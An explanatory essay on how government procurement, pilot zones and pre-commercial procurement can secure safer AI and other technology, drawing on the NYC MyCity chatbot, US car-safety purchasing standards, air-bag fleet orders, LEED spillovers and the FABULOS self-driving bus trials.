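# Government procurement and pilot deployments as a way to obtain safer AI

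## How governments buy and trial AI

Public procurement is the formal process by which a government buys goods and services from outside suppliers. Public authorities in the European Union spend around €2.6 trillion a year through it, about 15% of GDP, according to the European Commission's *Questions and answers on the EU Public Procurement Act*. Governments now buy AI too. US federal agencies more than doubled their use of AI from 2023 to 2024, according to *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress. GAO examined 13 purchases in detail, including face matching at airport security, seizure detection for veterans, image analysis that picks out possible military targets, and a chatbot bundled with building-maintenance software.

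Governments also open roads, hospitals and offices to trials of systems they may never buy. Whether the government is buying a system or hosting a trial, it has something the vendor wants, so officials can ask for a safer system than the vendor would otherwise supply. The safety they gain depends first on what they ask for.

### Safety properties and promises

A safety property is a stated feature of a system's behaviour that limits harm and is testable in principle. Examples are a maximum failure rate and a safe stop when a vehicle loses its data connection. A promise of good practice is a looser commitment by the vendor or agency to act responsibly, monitor the system and keep improving it.

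New York City launched its MyCity chatbot as a pilot in October 2023 to answer business owners' questions about local rules. It was promoted at the time as a source of "actionable and trusted information", according to Allen's Reuters story *New York City defends AI chatbot that advised entrepreneurs to break laws*. Reporters who tried it in 2024 got answers that would have led a business to break the law. For example, the chatbot said that an employer could take a cut of workers' tips, a landlord could discriminate against tenants with federal housing vouchers, and a shop could refuse cash, according to The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026). The city kept the service running, as The Markup's *Malfunctioning NYC AI Chatbot Still Active* (2024) reported, and posted a notice against using its answers as legal or professional advice. Building the chatbot's foundations alone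 had reportedly cost nearly $600,000. The next mayor called it "functionally unusable", and the city took it down in February 2026.

The word "trusted" does not specify a level of error at which the product fails. The city could instead have collected 500 questions that business owners really ask, had its lawyers determine the correct answers, kept the list from the vendor, and required that no more than five of the chatbot's replies would lead a user to break the law. The chatbot would then have passed or failed before any business owner used it. This test would still be crude, because a chatbot could pass by declining to answer almost everything, so the city would also need to set a minimum rate of useful replies. This is a practical concern, because The Markup found that after the bad press, the city improved some answers but also appeared to narrow the range of questions the chatbot would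 take.

### The steps of a purchase

An ordinary purchase starts with a need and moves through a published specification, bids, evaluation, a contract, acceptance and eventually renewal. OMB's *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025), a memo from the White House budget office that binds most agencies, makes the American federal version easy to follow. AGORA's *Memo 25-22 (Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government)* (2025), an entry in an online archive of AI policy, has a plain-text copy of the memo's later steps. The memo doesn't cover national security systems or common commercial software, such as a word processor, where AI is only a built-in extra.

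The agency first works out what it needs. OMB wants a team with expertise in purchasing, security, privacy, civil rights, and law to draw up an initial list of risks and judge whether the system is likely to have "high-impact" uses. A use is high-impact if the AI's output is the main basis for decisions that significantly affect, for example, someone's life, civil rights, or access to housing or credit. The label brings documentation and risk-management duties later, so a system that wrongly goes unlabeled can avoid them. At this stage, no vendor has any obligations, and only the agency's own reviewers can require that this work be done.

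Agencies sometimes acquire AI without having set any requirements for it. The General Services Administration, which buys on behalf of other agencies, got a chatbot in maintenance software because the vendor offered it as an extra, and officials told the Government Accountability Office (GAO) that they had set no requirement for it. According to GAO, agencies get new features faster this way, but without contract terms written for AI they run a greater risk of unexpected costs and of "model drift", a decline in reliability over time.

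Next the agency publishes a specification and invites bids. A limit on wrong legal answers would belong in the specification, so that every bidder can price the same requirement and the agency can reject any bid that does not meet it. For high-impact uses, OMB also wants vendors to learn at this stage what documentation they will have to provide. The memo favours specifications that state the desired result and leave the method to the vendor. This suits safety properties, which also describe results.

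An agency evaluating bids can make safety a pass mark or award points for it. If it awards points, a vendor that scores poorly on safety can make up for it with a lower price. In September 2026 the European Commission proposed that quality criteria should generally carry at least 30% of the weight in an award, but buyers would choose the criteria and could meet the 30% without scoring safety at all. Open Contracting Partnership's *Your role as a procurement officer*, a guide for public buyers, suggests training data and risk mitigation as criteria for AI. OMB's memo also requires agencies to test the systems on offer "to the greatest extent practicable". The penalty for a vendor at this step is losing the sale, which works only if someone at the agency can tell a good system from a bad one. Officials buying a system to help assess veterans' benefit claims told GAO that they struggled to set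 effective evaluation factors because they had too little technical expertise.

The contract then makes the winner's claims binding, but only those written into it. According to AGORA's copy of the memo, agencies must secure the right to monitor and evaluate the system regularly. When they run their own evaluations, they must use data they have defined, which should be inaccessible to the vendor and similar to what the system will encounter in use. OMB only encourages agencies to require that a new version meet performance standards before release, or that the vendor roll back to the old version if the new one falls short. This is arguably the more important term for a product that changes every few months.

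American states appear to put few AI-specific demands in their contracts. The Federation of American Scientists' *How State Should Purchase AI to Ensure Accountable Use* (2026) analysed thousands of AI contracts in California, Florida and Utah and classed 77% of their provisions as boilerplate. Transparency accounted for 5.3% of provisions, cybersecurity for 3.0%, and fairness and accountability for 2.4%. Counting provisions is a rough measure, since one clause with a hard error limit could constrain a vendor more than fifty vague ones, but the figures provide no evidence that AI-specific demands are routine.

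A delivered system must pass an acceptance test before the buyer takes it or pays for it. *52.246-4 Inspection of Services-Fixed-Price* (1996), a standard US clause, allows the government to inspect and test all the services a contract calls for, as far as practicable. NASBP (2014), a trade association for the surety-bond business, describes the agency's remedies if the work falls short. The agency can correct the fault itself and bill the contractor, keep the faulty work and cut the price, or, most drastically, terminate the contract for default.

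These remedies are of little use unless the work has failed to meet a written requirement. The Defense Department learned this with Maven, its system for finding possible targets in imagery. To get the technology quickly, it first funded Maven without well-defined requirements, and officials told GAO that they then could not hold vendors to account for weekly deliverables. They are now adding performance requirements before awarding follow-on contracts.

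Government agencies do part of the enforcement themselves. An agency official must authorise an AI system before it goes live. A companion OMB memo, summarised by the National Law Review, also requires agencies to stop or pause any high-impact AI that does not meet minimum safeguards. This duty applies to the agency and affects the vendor only through the contract.

An agency's last chance to make a demand of a vendor comes at renewal, when it can decline to continue. The vendor need not take that threat seriously if leaving would cost the agency too much, a situation called vendor lock-in. The agency also needs a record of what went wrong. Staff at the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) found that a model for assessing disaster damage had trouble distinguishing between types of dwelling, but they did not document the finding, and FEMA continued with the vendor for another 12 months.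 It had retired the system by February 2026.

Many purchases skip some of these steps. FEMA bought another tool, which helps communities plan for natural hazards, through an existing contract because a new one would have taken too long. Under the existing terms, it had no way to require testing after the award. States often adopt a contract that another state has already negotiated, and the Federation of American Scientists warns that this can lock many jurisdictions into the same terms. Agencies also acquire AI when they renew contracts for older software to which the vendor has added AI features. In each case the agency saves time by skipping the specification, the stage at which safety requirements are easiest to add.

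### Payer, host and licensor

In all these arrangements the government is a payer, and it can penalize a company by withholding money. It can also be a host, which lends a company its roads, data or premises and can withdraw access, or a licensor, which permits something the law would otherwise forbid and can withdraw the permit.

A government is purchasing AI in the strict sense only if it pays for it. The European Union's *Directive 2014/24/EU of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2014) uses "acquisition" broadly to mean obtaining the benefit of a service, without necessarily owning anything, so a subscription to a chatbot counts. But EU procurement rules cover only acquisitions made under a public contract "for consideration", meaning in exchange for payment or something else of value. The rules do not apply to a city that merely lets a carmaker test vehicles on its streets,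 because the city has acquired nothing.

People confuse the roles of buyer, host and regulator because one authority often holds two of them. New York, for example, both paid for MyCity and hosted it on the city's website. But each role carries a different sanction. A company that loses a government contract can still sell the same product to other customers, while one that loses a permit must stop the permitted activity altogether. A company running a free trial has no public payment to lose, so the host's leverage depends on how much the company wants access to the road or the data.

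### Four instruments

Ordinary procurement follows the steps above and suits products that already exist or that a vendor can build to order. With AI, agencies often buy an ongoing service rather than a finished product, so monitoring after the award is as important as testing at delivery.

In pre-commercial procurement, a European method, a public buyer pays several rival firms to develop a product in stages and drops the weaker ones at each stage. The firms keep the intellectual property. According to the European Commission's *Pre-Commercial Procurement*, the research contract is separate from any later purchase in commercial volumes. The main benefit for a young company is a first customer, a government that buys or trials its product before an established market exists. The method is still marginal. The European Commission's *Questions and answers on the European Innovation Act* estimates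 that all public purchasing of research and development in the EU makes up about 0.6% of public procurement.

Scenario opening is a Chinese policy of offering real settings, such as roads, hospitals or city services, where firms can test and apply new technology. A November 2025 national guideline names 22 fields for it, according to Xinhua's *China unveils guideline to accelerate creation of scenarios for new tech, products* (2025). The government acts mainly as host, though it may also buy technology it has tried.

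A pilot zone is an area in which a government permits a technology, such as driverless cars, under special conditions. China Daily reports that Shenzhen, Guangzhou, Wuhan and Chongqing have zones for driverless vehicles, in settings that range from dense city districts to tunnels and ports. The government both hosts and licenses these trials. The closest European equivalent is the regulatory sandbox, a time-limited trial supervised by an authority, sometimes with temporary exemptions from existing rules.

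### Where opinions divide

Some people think public purchasing brings safer products to market, for private customers as well as for the state. Others want safety settled earlier, while a product is still in development or on trial. Sceptics see contracts as a weak substitute for regulation, and others think a powerful buyer may ask for less safety. They disagree about whether a government is a large enough customer to change what vendors sell, whether anyone can write safety into a contract and check it, whether pilots find faults and anyone acts on them, and whether a government can leave a vendor it is unhappy with.

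## The case that public purchasing brings safer products to market

Optimists about public purchasing think a government can make products safer for everyone by refusing to buy unsafe ones, without regulating private sales. A vendor that redesigns a product to win a public contract may find it cheaper to sell the new version to all its customers than to maintain two versions. People who have no dealings with the government then get the safer product too, an effect called a spillover.

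### Demand as an instrument of policy

The argument comes from research on innovation. Governments that want new technology often fund research and hope that firms will turn the results into products. They can also use demand-side levers, which change what firms make by changing what customers will buy. Edler and Georghiou (2007), in *Public procurement and innovation*, count regulation, standard-setting and public procurement as the main levers of this kind. Economists discussed the idea in the 1970s, and it returned to European politics in 2004, when France, Germany and Britain urged the European Council to use public procurement to encourage innovation.

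*Public Procurement for Innovation as a Mission-oriented Innovation Policy* (Edquist and Zabala-Iturriagagoitia, 2012) recommends purchasing as a way to tackle large social problems. It classifies purchases partly by who will use the product. An agency that buys safer cars for its own staff benefits even if no private buyer follows, but one that buys mainly to start a market has failed if none appears.

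An early public customer is especially useful to a vendor. It takes on the risk of using an unproven product, the vendor learns from the faults that turn up, and private customers can see how the product performs before buying it. *Trends and Challenges in Demand-Side Innovation Policies in Europe* lists the internet, the GSM mobile-phone standard, jet engines and high-speed rail among the famous successes of demand-side policy, but credits them to "regulation, standards or public procurement" without separating the three. Governments often apply several policies to the same product, which makes it hard to know what purchasing alone would have achieved.

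Applied to safety, the argument rests on four premises. The buyer must be large, or must arrive early enough that the vendor has few other customers. The requirement must be clear. Meeting it must have a high fixed cost but a low cost per copy. And the vendor must sell much the same products to everyone.

Public buyers can set a clear requirement without dictating a design. *Functional procurement for innovation, welfare, and the environment* (Edquist and Zabala-Iturriagagoitia, 2020) advises them to describe the problem they want solved or the function they need, and to let suppliers design the product. OMB's memo on buying AI gives agencies the same advice.

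The argument seems to suit AI in some respects. Much of the cost of making a model safer comes from developing and testing it, and the vendor can then copy the improved model very cheaply. The Federation of American Scientists wants states to use their purchasing to make AI accountable. How a vendor responds to such a demand will depend on how much the contract is worth to it.

### The vendor's decision

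A vendor has a commercial reason to accept a requirement when its margin on the contract, plus the value of any other sales that compliance unlocks, exceeds the cost of compliance. In symbols, it accepts when

mV + S > C

where V is the value of the contract, m is the vendor's profit margin before it pays for compliance, S is the extra profit from other customers, and C is the cost of compliance.

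Suppose the margin is 30% and compliance costs $40 million. A $200 million contract brings in $60 million of profit, so the vendor gains $20 million by accepting even if nobody else buys the safer product. A $50 million contract brings in only $15 million, so the vendor would lose $25 million and would need about $83 million of additional sales at the same margin to break even. Without additional sales, the smallest contract worth accepting is about $133 million.

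Small buyers can improve these numbers by acting together. If four agencies with $50 million each set the same requirement, the vendor has $200 million in sales at stake. American states often adopt one another's contracts, which could spread good terms as easily as poor ones. A buyer can also pay part of the compliance cost itself. In the example, $25 million of public money would let the vendor break even on the $50 million contract, though the government would then be funding development as well as buying a product.

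Whether private customers benefit depends heavily on what the $40 million pays for. If it pays for a one-time redesign, the vendor can extend the improvement to everyone at almost no further cost. But if it pays for $4,000 of extra parts in each of 10,000 government machines, fitting the same parts to 190,000 machines for private customers would cost another $760 million. The vendor would then probably build a special government model and leave its other models unchanged.

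A change made for a government buyer can also reduce sales to other customers. A chatbot that declines more questions may satisfy a cautious agency but annoy other users, which gives the vendor a reason to maintain two versions despite the added cost.

The calculation also assumes that a vendor that refuses the requirement loses the contract. If the agency drops the requirement whenever bidders stay away, a vendor can refuse it and still make the sale. Firms will not necessarily bid simply because the customer is a government, so a buyer that wants more safety has to be able to pay for it. Walberg (1968), writing in the trade magazine *Automotive Fleet*, described how the General Services Administration (GSA) was having trouble buying sedans. By law it could pay no more than $1,500 for each, prices were rising, and bids were scarce. Officials were considering compact cars, possibly including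 foreign ones for the first time.

### Safety standards for government cars

The US government tried to improve car safety through purchasing before regulating it nationally. Before regulation, carmakers generally treated safety as a matter of educating drivers and doubted that customers would pay for safer designs, according to *An Analysis of Industry Responses to Federal Regulations in Safety Requirements* (Bunch and Kubacki, 1978), a University of Michigan study for the federal road-safety regulator. In the model's terms, carmakers expected little or no profit from other sales. A public buyer should be most useful in this situation, because private demand will not produce the improvement.

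The U.S. Congress's *Public Law 88-515* (1964) prohibited the federal government from buying passenger vehicles that lacked the safety devices required by the General Services Administration (GSA). The law gave GSA a year to publish standards, and the ban took effect a year and 90 days after publication. It did not apply to private sales. The Federal Supply Service, GSA's purchasing arm, issued the first version, *Standard safety devices for automotive vehicles* (1965), on June 30, effective September 28, 1966. According to GSA's *Administrator's Annual Report, Fiscal Year 1966*, there were 17 standards for 1967 models and 26 for 1968 models.

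Private buyers soon got much of the same equipment. In autumn 1966, Time's *The Safety Lines* reported that almost all 1967 models had dual brakes, collapsible steering columns, four-way flashers and extra padding as standard. Congress had by then passed a law to regulate all new cars, but its requirements would not become mandatory until the 1968 model year. Carmakers had therefore changed nearly their whole range in the first model year the purchasing rule covered, a year before regulation required it. This fits the optimistic account, in which government purchasing requirements spill over into the private market.

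However, the carmakers had other reasons to act. In March 1965, before GSA had published any standards, Lewis (1965) noted in *Report From the Editor* that Chrysler would make rear seat belts standard from April, and that Ford and American Motors would do so on their 1966 models. General Motors then made six safety features standard on all its 1966 cars, also before the purchasing rule took effect. Time's *Steps Toward Safety* attributed that decision to demands from Congress. By 1966 the Senate was holding hearings on car safety, after Ralph Nader had attacked the Chevrolet Corvair in *Unsafe at Any Speed* and fought publicly with General Motors.

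Carmakers may have moved early because they expected the purchasing rule, but the prospect of regulation probably mattered more. GSA's motor pools contained only 47,857 vehicles in fiscal 1966, and GSA would have replaced only some of them each year. Unless the changes were very cheap, orders on that scale seem too small to justify redesigning almost every American car. The purchasing law may have mattered partly because it made regulation look more likely.

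Bunch and Kubacki found that manufacturers had already spent more than eight years developing the collapsible steering column when regulators took it up. Research at Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory and elsewhere had identified it as one of the most promising ways to reduce deaths and injuries. A purchase requirement could have sped up the column's introduction, but it did not lead to its invention.

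GSA's influence on the regulation itself is much easier to trace. *Public Law 89-563* (U.S. Congress, 1966), dated September 9, 1966, provided for safety standards for motor vehicles in general. *FMVSS Interpretation* (Carter, 1972), a letter written on the new regulator's behalf, explains that the regulator had to base its initial standards on existing ones as far as possible. GSA already had a set of standards it could use. According to *Automotive Parts & Accessories Association, Inc. v. Boyd* (McGowan, 1968), a federal appeals court opinion, the regulator proposed 23 standards on November 30, 1966 and issued rules on 20 of the subjects on January 31, 1967, less than five months after the law passed.

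Of the 22 original passenger-car standards that Bunch and Kubacki list, 16 came at least partly from GSA's purchasing standards. For the steering-column standard, for example, the regulator rewrote a GSA document because Congress had left it so little time. The standard limited the force on a test body's chest to 2,500 pounds when the body struck the steering control system at 15 miles per hour. Engineers could test for this, and the standard left the choice of design to the manufacturer.

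The figure of 16 out of 22 shows where the text came from, not how many safety improvements GSA caused. Carmakers had already put the required windshield-wiping devices on every production car, standardized the order of gears on the shift lever, and fitted the required door latches before regulation. In these cases GSA wrote down what the industry was already doing, which prevents a manufacturer from dropping a feature later but does not make the typical new car any safer.

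It may also explain why carmakers approved of nearly all the first standards. They were less favorable toward the ten that followed in 1969–71, when the regulator relied more on its own ideas, and regarded four of those as questionable or a nuisance. Bunch and Kubacki took these ratings from a consultant who had spent years monitoring safety standards for the manufacturers' trade association, so the ratings show the industry's opinion and little more.

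GSA seems to have stopped leading on safety standards once regulation covered all cars. In a 1970 study, *Roles of General Services Administration and Department of Transportation*, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) recommended that GSA "again" adopt stricter standards for government cars than those for all vehicles, and that the Department of Transportation use the resulting experience when it raised the general standards. The purchasing rule remains in the U.S. Code under the title *Prohibition on acquisition or purchase of motor vehicles by Federal Government*.

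Purchasing therefore gave the regulator a tested starting point and probably saved it a lot of time. But it took regulation to make every carmaker comply, including those with no interest in selling to the government.

### The air-bag order

Regulators first tried to require air bags or similar protection, but failed for more than a decade. In November 1970 the National Highway Safety Bureau (1970) announced that all cars built after July 1, 1973 would need front-seat protection that worked without any action by the occupant, such as an air bag or a self-fastening belt. The requirement did not take effect on schedule, and the Reagan administration revoked a later version in 1981. The Supreme Court ruled in 1983 that the revocation was unlawful.

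Gerald Carmen, the new head of the General Services Administration (GSA), wanted to use the agency's purchases to improve products for the whole country. Nader reported in *Government Could Become Nation's Shrewdest Consumer* that Carmen had been pressing manufacturers since 1982 to fit better windshields, stronger bumpers and high-mounted brake lights to government cars. GSA then drew up a specification for 5,000 cars with air bags. General Motors opposed it, and Ford was the only company to bid.

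The government covered the extra cost. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the successor to the Highway Safety Bureau, expected to pay about $1,050 more per car, or $5.25 million for 5,000 cars, according to GAO's *Status of Two Department of Transportation Air Bag Projects* (1984). NHTSA had authority to spend the money because the project counted as research and development. Ford's decision was easier than that of the vendor in the worked example because a public agency had agreed to pay for compliance separately.

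When the cars arrived in February 1985, the transportation secretary presented them as a demonstration of the government's purchasing power. In Dole (1985), *Delivery of Ford Airbag Cars*, she said she hoped manufacturers would offer air bags to anyone who wanted them and companies would order them for their own fleets. GSA later bought another 1,500 Fords with air bags for $12 million, or $8,000 a car, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Government to Buy Cars Equipped With Air Bags*.

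GAO had warned that the project would be too small to give statistically significant evidence on deaths and injuries. It expected to learn whether the industry could produce air bags, whether they worked reliably and whether fleet drivers would accept them. The results on reliability were encouraging. *Crash Experience of Government Sponsored Air Bag Vehicles Through March 31, 1989* (Roberts 1989) covered the Fords and 539 police cars that NHTSA had helped fit with air bags. The bags had inflated in 167 crashes, none of which caused a severe or critical injury. NHTSA knew of no case in which a bag had failed to inflate as designed. One driver died when a Ford and a heavy truck collided at a closing speed of about 95 miles per hour, destroying the car's electrical system before the sensors could act.

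Two air bags had inflated in parked, empty cars without any collision, one in a police car and one in a Ford. Engineers changed both designs to prevent it from happening again. A laboratory crash test might not reveal a fault like this. The government's purchase also provided useful experience on the road, where the federal Fords had covered an estimated 250 million miles.

Private buyers could soon get the same equipment. By 1986 Ford was offering driver air bags as an option on the Tempo and the similar Mercury Topaz, according to *Saving Face* (1986), an article in the US Air Force safety magazine Driver. Insurers including Travelers and Allstate bought air-bag Tempos for their own fleets. In 1988 Chrysler made driver air bags standard on six car lines, according to Automotive Fleet's *Chrysler Introduces Driver-Side Air Bags* (1988).

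Advocates of purchasing credit GSA's order with starting this competition, but a federal safety rule is an obvious rival explanation. *An Estimated 15,000 Saved by Airbags in Last 20 Years* (Automotive Fleet, 2004) recounts that on July 11, 1984, months before the first Fords were due, Dole signed a rule requiring driver air bags or automatic seat belts in all cars by 1989. Carmakers planning late-1980s models had to install one or the other, whether or not they sold anything to GSA. But they could not be sure the rule would last, because it would be cancelled if enough states passed seat-belt laws.

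The timing suggests that government purchasing had some influence on Ford. According to Nader, Ford was willing to supply air bags before Carmen left office at the end of February 1984, so its offer came before Dole signed the rule. But the Supreme Court had already ruled against the government's attempt to abandon the requirement, so Ford was also under some regulatory pressure. The later rule let carmakers choose automatic belts instead, and Ford's experience with the government cars may have made air bags look like the better choice.

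The order deserves less credit for the spread of air bags across the industry. In early 1988, most of the cars with air bags on American roads were Mercedes, which a contract with Ford does not explain. The extra $1,050 for an air bag was also a lot to add to a car of this price, and Ford at first made air bags optional for private customers. The purchase probably brought an American manufacturer into the market a few years sooner, while the general rule gave the others a reason to follow.

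### Green buildings in California

Neither of the car cases has a comparison group. *Government Green Procurement Spillovers* (Simcoe and Toffel, 2014) does, and it is a more careful test of whether public requirements spread to private customers, although it concerns energy and materials in buildings rather than safety. The study uses data on 735 California cities from 2001 to 2008. Some had adopted policies requiring new municipal buildings to meet an environmental standard, usually LEED, a certification that a nonprofit council awards on a points system. The policies in the main comparison applied only to the cities' own buildings.

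Cities that adopt such a policy are likely to be greener and richer than others, so their private developers might have built green anyway. To account for this, Simcoe and Toffel compared 26 adopting cities with 180 others of similar size and Toyota Prius ownership, which they used as a sign of how much residents cared about the environment. The two groups also looked similar in income, education and support for environmental ballot measures. Simcoe and Toffel left out California's four largest cities because those had no good match.

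Private developers in the adopting cities registered 2.1 more buildings a year for LEED certification than developers in the matched cities. Simcoe and Toffel describe this as a 30% increase, relative to an average of 7.4 private registrations per city over the whole period. Cities without a policy that bordered an adopting city had 0.15 more private registrations a year than their own matched group, a 12% increase. Even if adopting cities had quietly given green projects faster permits, that would not directly explain the increase in neighbouring cities, because a city council can speed up permits only within its own boundaries.

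A second analysis followed the cities before and after they adopted their policies. The estimated effect in the adopting cities was again positive but not statistically significant, while the effect in neighbouring cities was significant. The 30% figure is therefore less certain than it looks, and much of the evidence for a real spillover comes from the smaller effect in neighbouring cities.

Simcoe and Toffel also examined why private developers responded, and the explanation that best fits their results is that the policies broke a deadlock. Developers hesitate to plan a green building when few local architects and contractors know LEED, and architects and contractors hesitate to learn it without demand. A city that commits to LEED for its own projects gives them a reason to start. The results did not support two other explanations. If the policies had mainly made people aware of LEED,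 the effect should have been larger in greener cities. If they had mainly lowered existing suppliers' prices, it should have been larger in small markets with little competition. Neither pattern appeared.

Adopting cities gained about nine more LEED-accredited professionals a year than their matched cities, although this estimate was only marginally significant. Further tests suggested that more accredited professionals led to more private green buildings, and vice versa. This kind of spillover does not require a vendor to sell the same product to everyone. For AI, a public requirement for outside safety testing might similarly create enough work for specialist testers, whom a private hospital or bank could then hire.

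The evidence that purchasing was the cause is strongest here. Simcoe and Toffel's group of adopters excludes seven cities that imposed green rules on private construction, and their data end before California's statewide green building policy took effect in August 2009. The paper acknowledges that developers may have been responding to rules they expected for private buildings. But unlike with cars, no general mandate was yet in force.

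The study measures the spread of a standard, and a standard can spread without achieving its purpose. Registration shows that a developer intends to seek certification. LEED awards points mostly for design features, and the evidence that certified buildings cost less to run is mixed. A fixed threshold can do harm if suppliers who would have far exceeded it settle for just passing. Governments may also entrench a weak standard, particularly if the firms that wrote it hoped to avoid stricter regulation.

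California's builders had good reasons to follow the cities' example. Governments account for about a quarter of American spending on construction maintenance and repair, certified buildings rent for 3–5% more, and LEED was becoming the leading standard. Simcoe and Toffel caution against applying their findings to markets where the government buys a small share, customers gain few direct benefits, and the standards are already mature. AI safety standards are still new, as LEED was, but it is less clear that private customers will pay more for a safer system or that governments buy enough AI to matter to vendors.

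## The case for settling safety during development and trials

A public buyer can get carmakers to fit a finished invention such as the collapsible steering column sooner, but it has little influence over the design. Some people want public authorities to get involved earlier, by paying for development or lending out roads and hospitals for trials, and to make their safety demands while the design is still cheap to change.

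### Why timing matters

In the earlier worked example, a $50 million contract brought the vendor $15 million in profit, too little to justify spending $40 million on compliance. If that $40 million is the cost of redesigning a finished product, and the same change would have cost $5 million at the prototype stage, the vendor would have gained $10 million by agreeing to it then. A small buyer that asks for a safety change during development may therefore get one that only a much larger buyer could get later.

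But an early buyer knows less about how the product will fail. The US government already had its own cars on the road when it learned that air bags could inflate in parked cars. Advocates of early involvement therefore want trials as well as early requirements, so that each round of testing can inform the next round of requirements.

The European Commission made a general version of this case in 2007. It argued that public buyers who try out working prototypes in real conditions can still influence companies' product plans and upcoming standards, and that they find out sooner which laws stand in the way and whether what they want is technically possible. The Commission mainly wanted better public services and stronger European companies. It noted that the US public sector spent $50 billion a year on buying research and development, 20 times as much as Europe, although defence and space accounted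 for most of the difference. Its reasoning applies to safety only if buyers make safety a requirement.

China's State Council, the country's cabinet, puts more weight on where a product is tested than on the development contract. Its November 2025 guideline, as summarized by Xinhua, presents scenarios, or real settings for trying out new technology, as a bridge between research and industry. A company can test its product in a working port or hospital, where faults should show up before the product is widely used.

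### How pre-commercial procurement works

In pre-commercial procurement, the buyers, often several public authorities from different countries, first discuss openly with suppliers what current technology can do. Then they publish a call for tenders. ETIP Bioenergy's *Legal Aspects of PCP Calls* (2026), a set of slides, recommends giving companies enough time to form consortia and using functional or performance-based requirements. For example, a city might ask for a bus that can get past a parked car unaided, without specifying its sensors.

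Several companies then win contracts for the same task. They start with a design on paper, the best of them build prototypes, and the best of those test a small first series in real use. The European Commission wants at least two companies to remain until the end, so that the buyers do not depend on one supplier. Parallel contracts could be particularly useful for safety because, if one company says a requirement is impossible, the buyers can see whether its rival has met it.

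In pre-commercial procurement, the companies and the buyers share the risks and benefits. The companies keep the intellectual property and charge less in return. The buyers can demand free use of the results for their own purposes and can require the companies to license them to others on fair terms. According to the European Commission's *Innovation Procurement* (2021), this arrangement cut the buyers' research costs by 50% on average. The companies can also offer a safer product to private customers, which is necessary for any spillover. They could not do this if a buyer paid for exclusive development, because the buyer would own the results.

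The research contract can include a few early units, but the European Commission says that supplies must make up less than half of the contract's value. If a city then wants a whole fleet, it holds a new competition, which companies that took no part in the research can also enter. This keeps the market open but weakens the incentive to meet demanding safety requirements, because a company that meets all of them has no guarantee of a sale, and the eventual buyer can write a new specification without them.

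The available figures suggest that many projects lead to some use. Buyers in 70% of the completed projects had deployed something developed in them, according to the European Commission's 2021 survey of buyers and contractors, and 86% of the companies that reached the last stage had put at least part of their solution on the market. However, the Commission funds these projects, and it says that every completed one delivered a working solution, which is surprising for a method intended for risky research. The figures also do not measure harm. SMART@FIRE, which developed smart protective equipment for firefighters, is the only completed project the Commission lists under safety, and it is not among the nine whose buyers had deployed a result.

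The EU's funding rules may make it easier to run trials than to buy the results. Its Horizon Europe research program covers 100% of the cost of pre-commercial procurement but only 50% of the cost of buying finished innovative products, according to slides published on gov.pl, the Polish government's website. A city that has completed one subsidized trial might therefore prefer a second trial to a purchase. The EU has tried to make purchases more likely to follow trials. In a 2025 call for proposals on CORDIS, its research database, it requires applicants with no commitment to buy to set out how they will prepare for a later purchase. In a CORDIS call for 2027, it asks them to involve the officials who make purchasing decisions.

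### FABULOS and the self-driving buses

FABULOS, which ran from 2018 to 2021, used pre-commercial procurement to develop small self-driving buses for short trips at the end of a journey. The buyers were public bodies from Finland, Estonia, Norway, the Netherlands, Greece and Portugal. They had €4.5 million to spend on suppliers, according to *FABULOS brought self-driving buses to the streets of Europe* by Forum Virium Helsinki, the City of Helsinki's innovation company, which led the project. The EU provided 90% of the project's funding and the participating cities paid the rest, according to *FABULOS* (Tikkanen, 2020), a presentation by the technical project manager.

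The buyers wanted a whole service, including vehicles, software and a control room. They assessed bids on nine functional criteria and three others on social and legal matters, according to Amsterdam Smart City's *FABULOS*. The buses had to drive among ordinary traffic at urban speeds, in nearly all weather, with no conductor on board. CORDIS's *Autonomous on-demand buses underway in the streets of Europe* reports that, for the street trials, staff had to be able to operate the buses remotely from a control room, the buses had to overtake obstacles such as parked cars by themselves, and a safety person could ride along only where local rules required one.

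An evaluator can test requirements like these by parking a car in front of a bus, but the requirements mostly describe what the bus can do. A bus that overtakes by itself is more useful than one that waits for help, but it is safer only if it rarely misjudges the gap. For the overtaking requirement to cover safety, the buyers would also need to set a limit on dangerous attempts.

Five consortia, made up of 16 companies and research organizations, won contracts in December 2018. The buyers reduced the number at each stage:

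| Stage | Start | Consortia | Approximate payment to each | Task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Design | January 2019 | 5 | €35,000 | Study whether the concept is feasible |
| Prototype | June 2019 | 4 | €250,000 | Test in a laboratory and on closed streets |
| Field test | April 2020 | 3 | €750,000 | Run buses in ordinary traffic |

Consortia received full payment for a stage even if they missed one of the evaluators' critical thresholds. All five were paid in full for their designs, although only four had reached the critical thresholds, according to a release from FABULOS. Four were then paid in full for their prototypes, according to Forum Virium Helsinki's *Three consortia will pilot self-driving shuttles as part of regular traffic*. Only three of them had reached all the critical thresholds, according to *Autonomous Vehicles*, a project page by TalTech, the Estonian university that helped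 build one of the buses.

Consortia that fell short were excluded from the next stage. One that failed after the prototype stage kept its €250,000 but lost the chance of another €750,000. This seems sensible for research, because companies are paid even if a difficult attempt fails, and the buyers can still withhold a substantial sum. The buyers have much less leverage in the last stage, when there is no further research contract to lose.

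The three remaining consortia were Sensible 4 of Finland with Shotl of Spain, the Norwegian-led Saga, and the Estonian group Mobile Civitatem. Each ran two trials between April 2020 and March 2021. Gjesdal in Norway hosted two of the trials, and Helsinki, Tallinn, Lamia in Greece and Helmond in the Netherlands hosted one each. Porto hosted none. *Robot bus fleets have been successfully tested in five European cities* (Automotive Industries, 2021) reports that Portugal was the only country where the vehicles did not get through the permission procedures.

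Each city posed its own difficulties. Gjesdal had a 12% slope, Helmond had many cyclists, and the Helsinki route passed Finland's second-busiest railway station. The Lamia trial was supposed to test the buses in high temperatures, but TalTech dates it from October 12 to December 18, so the buses missed the Greek summer.

Altogether the buses drove 13,675 km in mixed traffic and carried 3,157 passengers, according to CORDIS's *Periodic Reporting for period 2*. Routes were 1.3 to 3.3 km long, and each trial lasted 45 to 50 days. The buses reached 30 km/h in Helsinki and Gjesdal and drove themselves 80% to 98% of the time, depending on the supplier.

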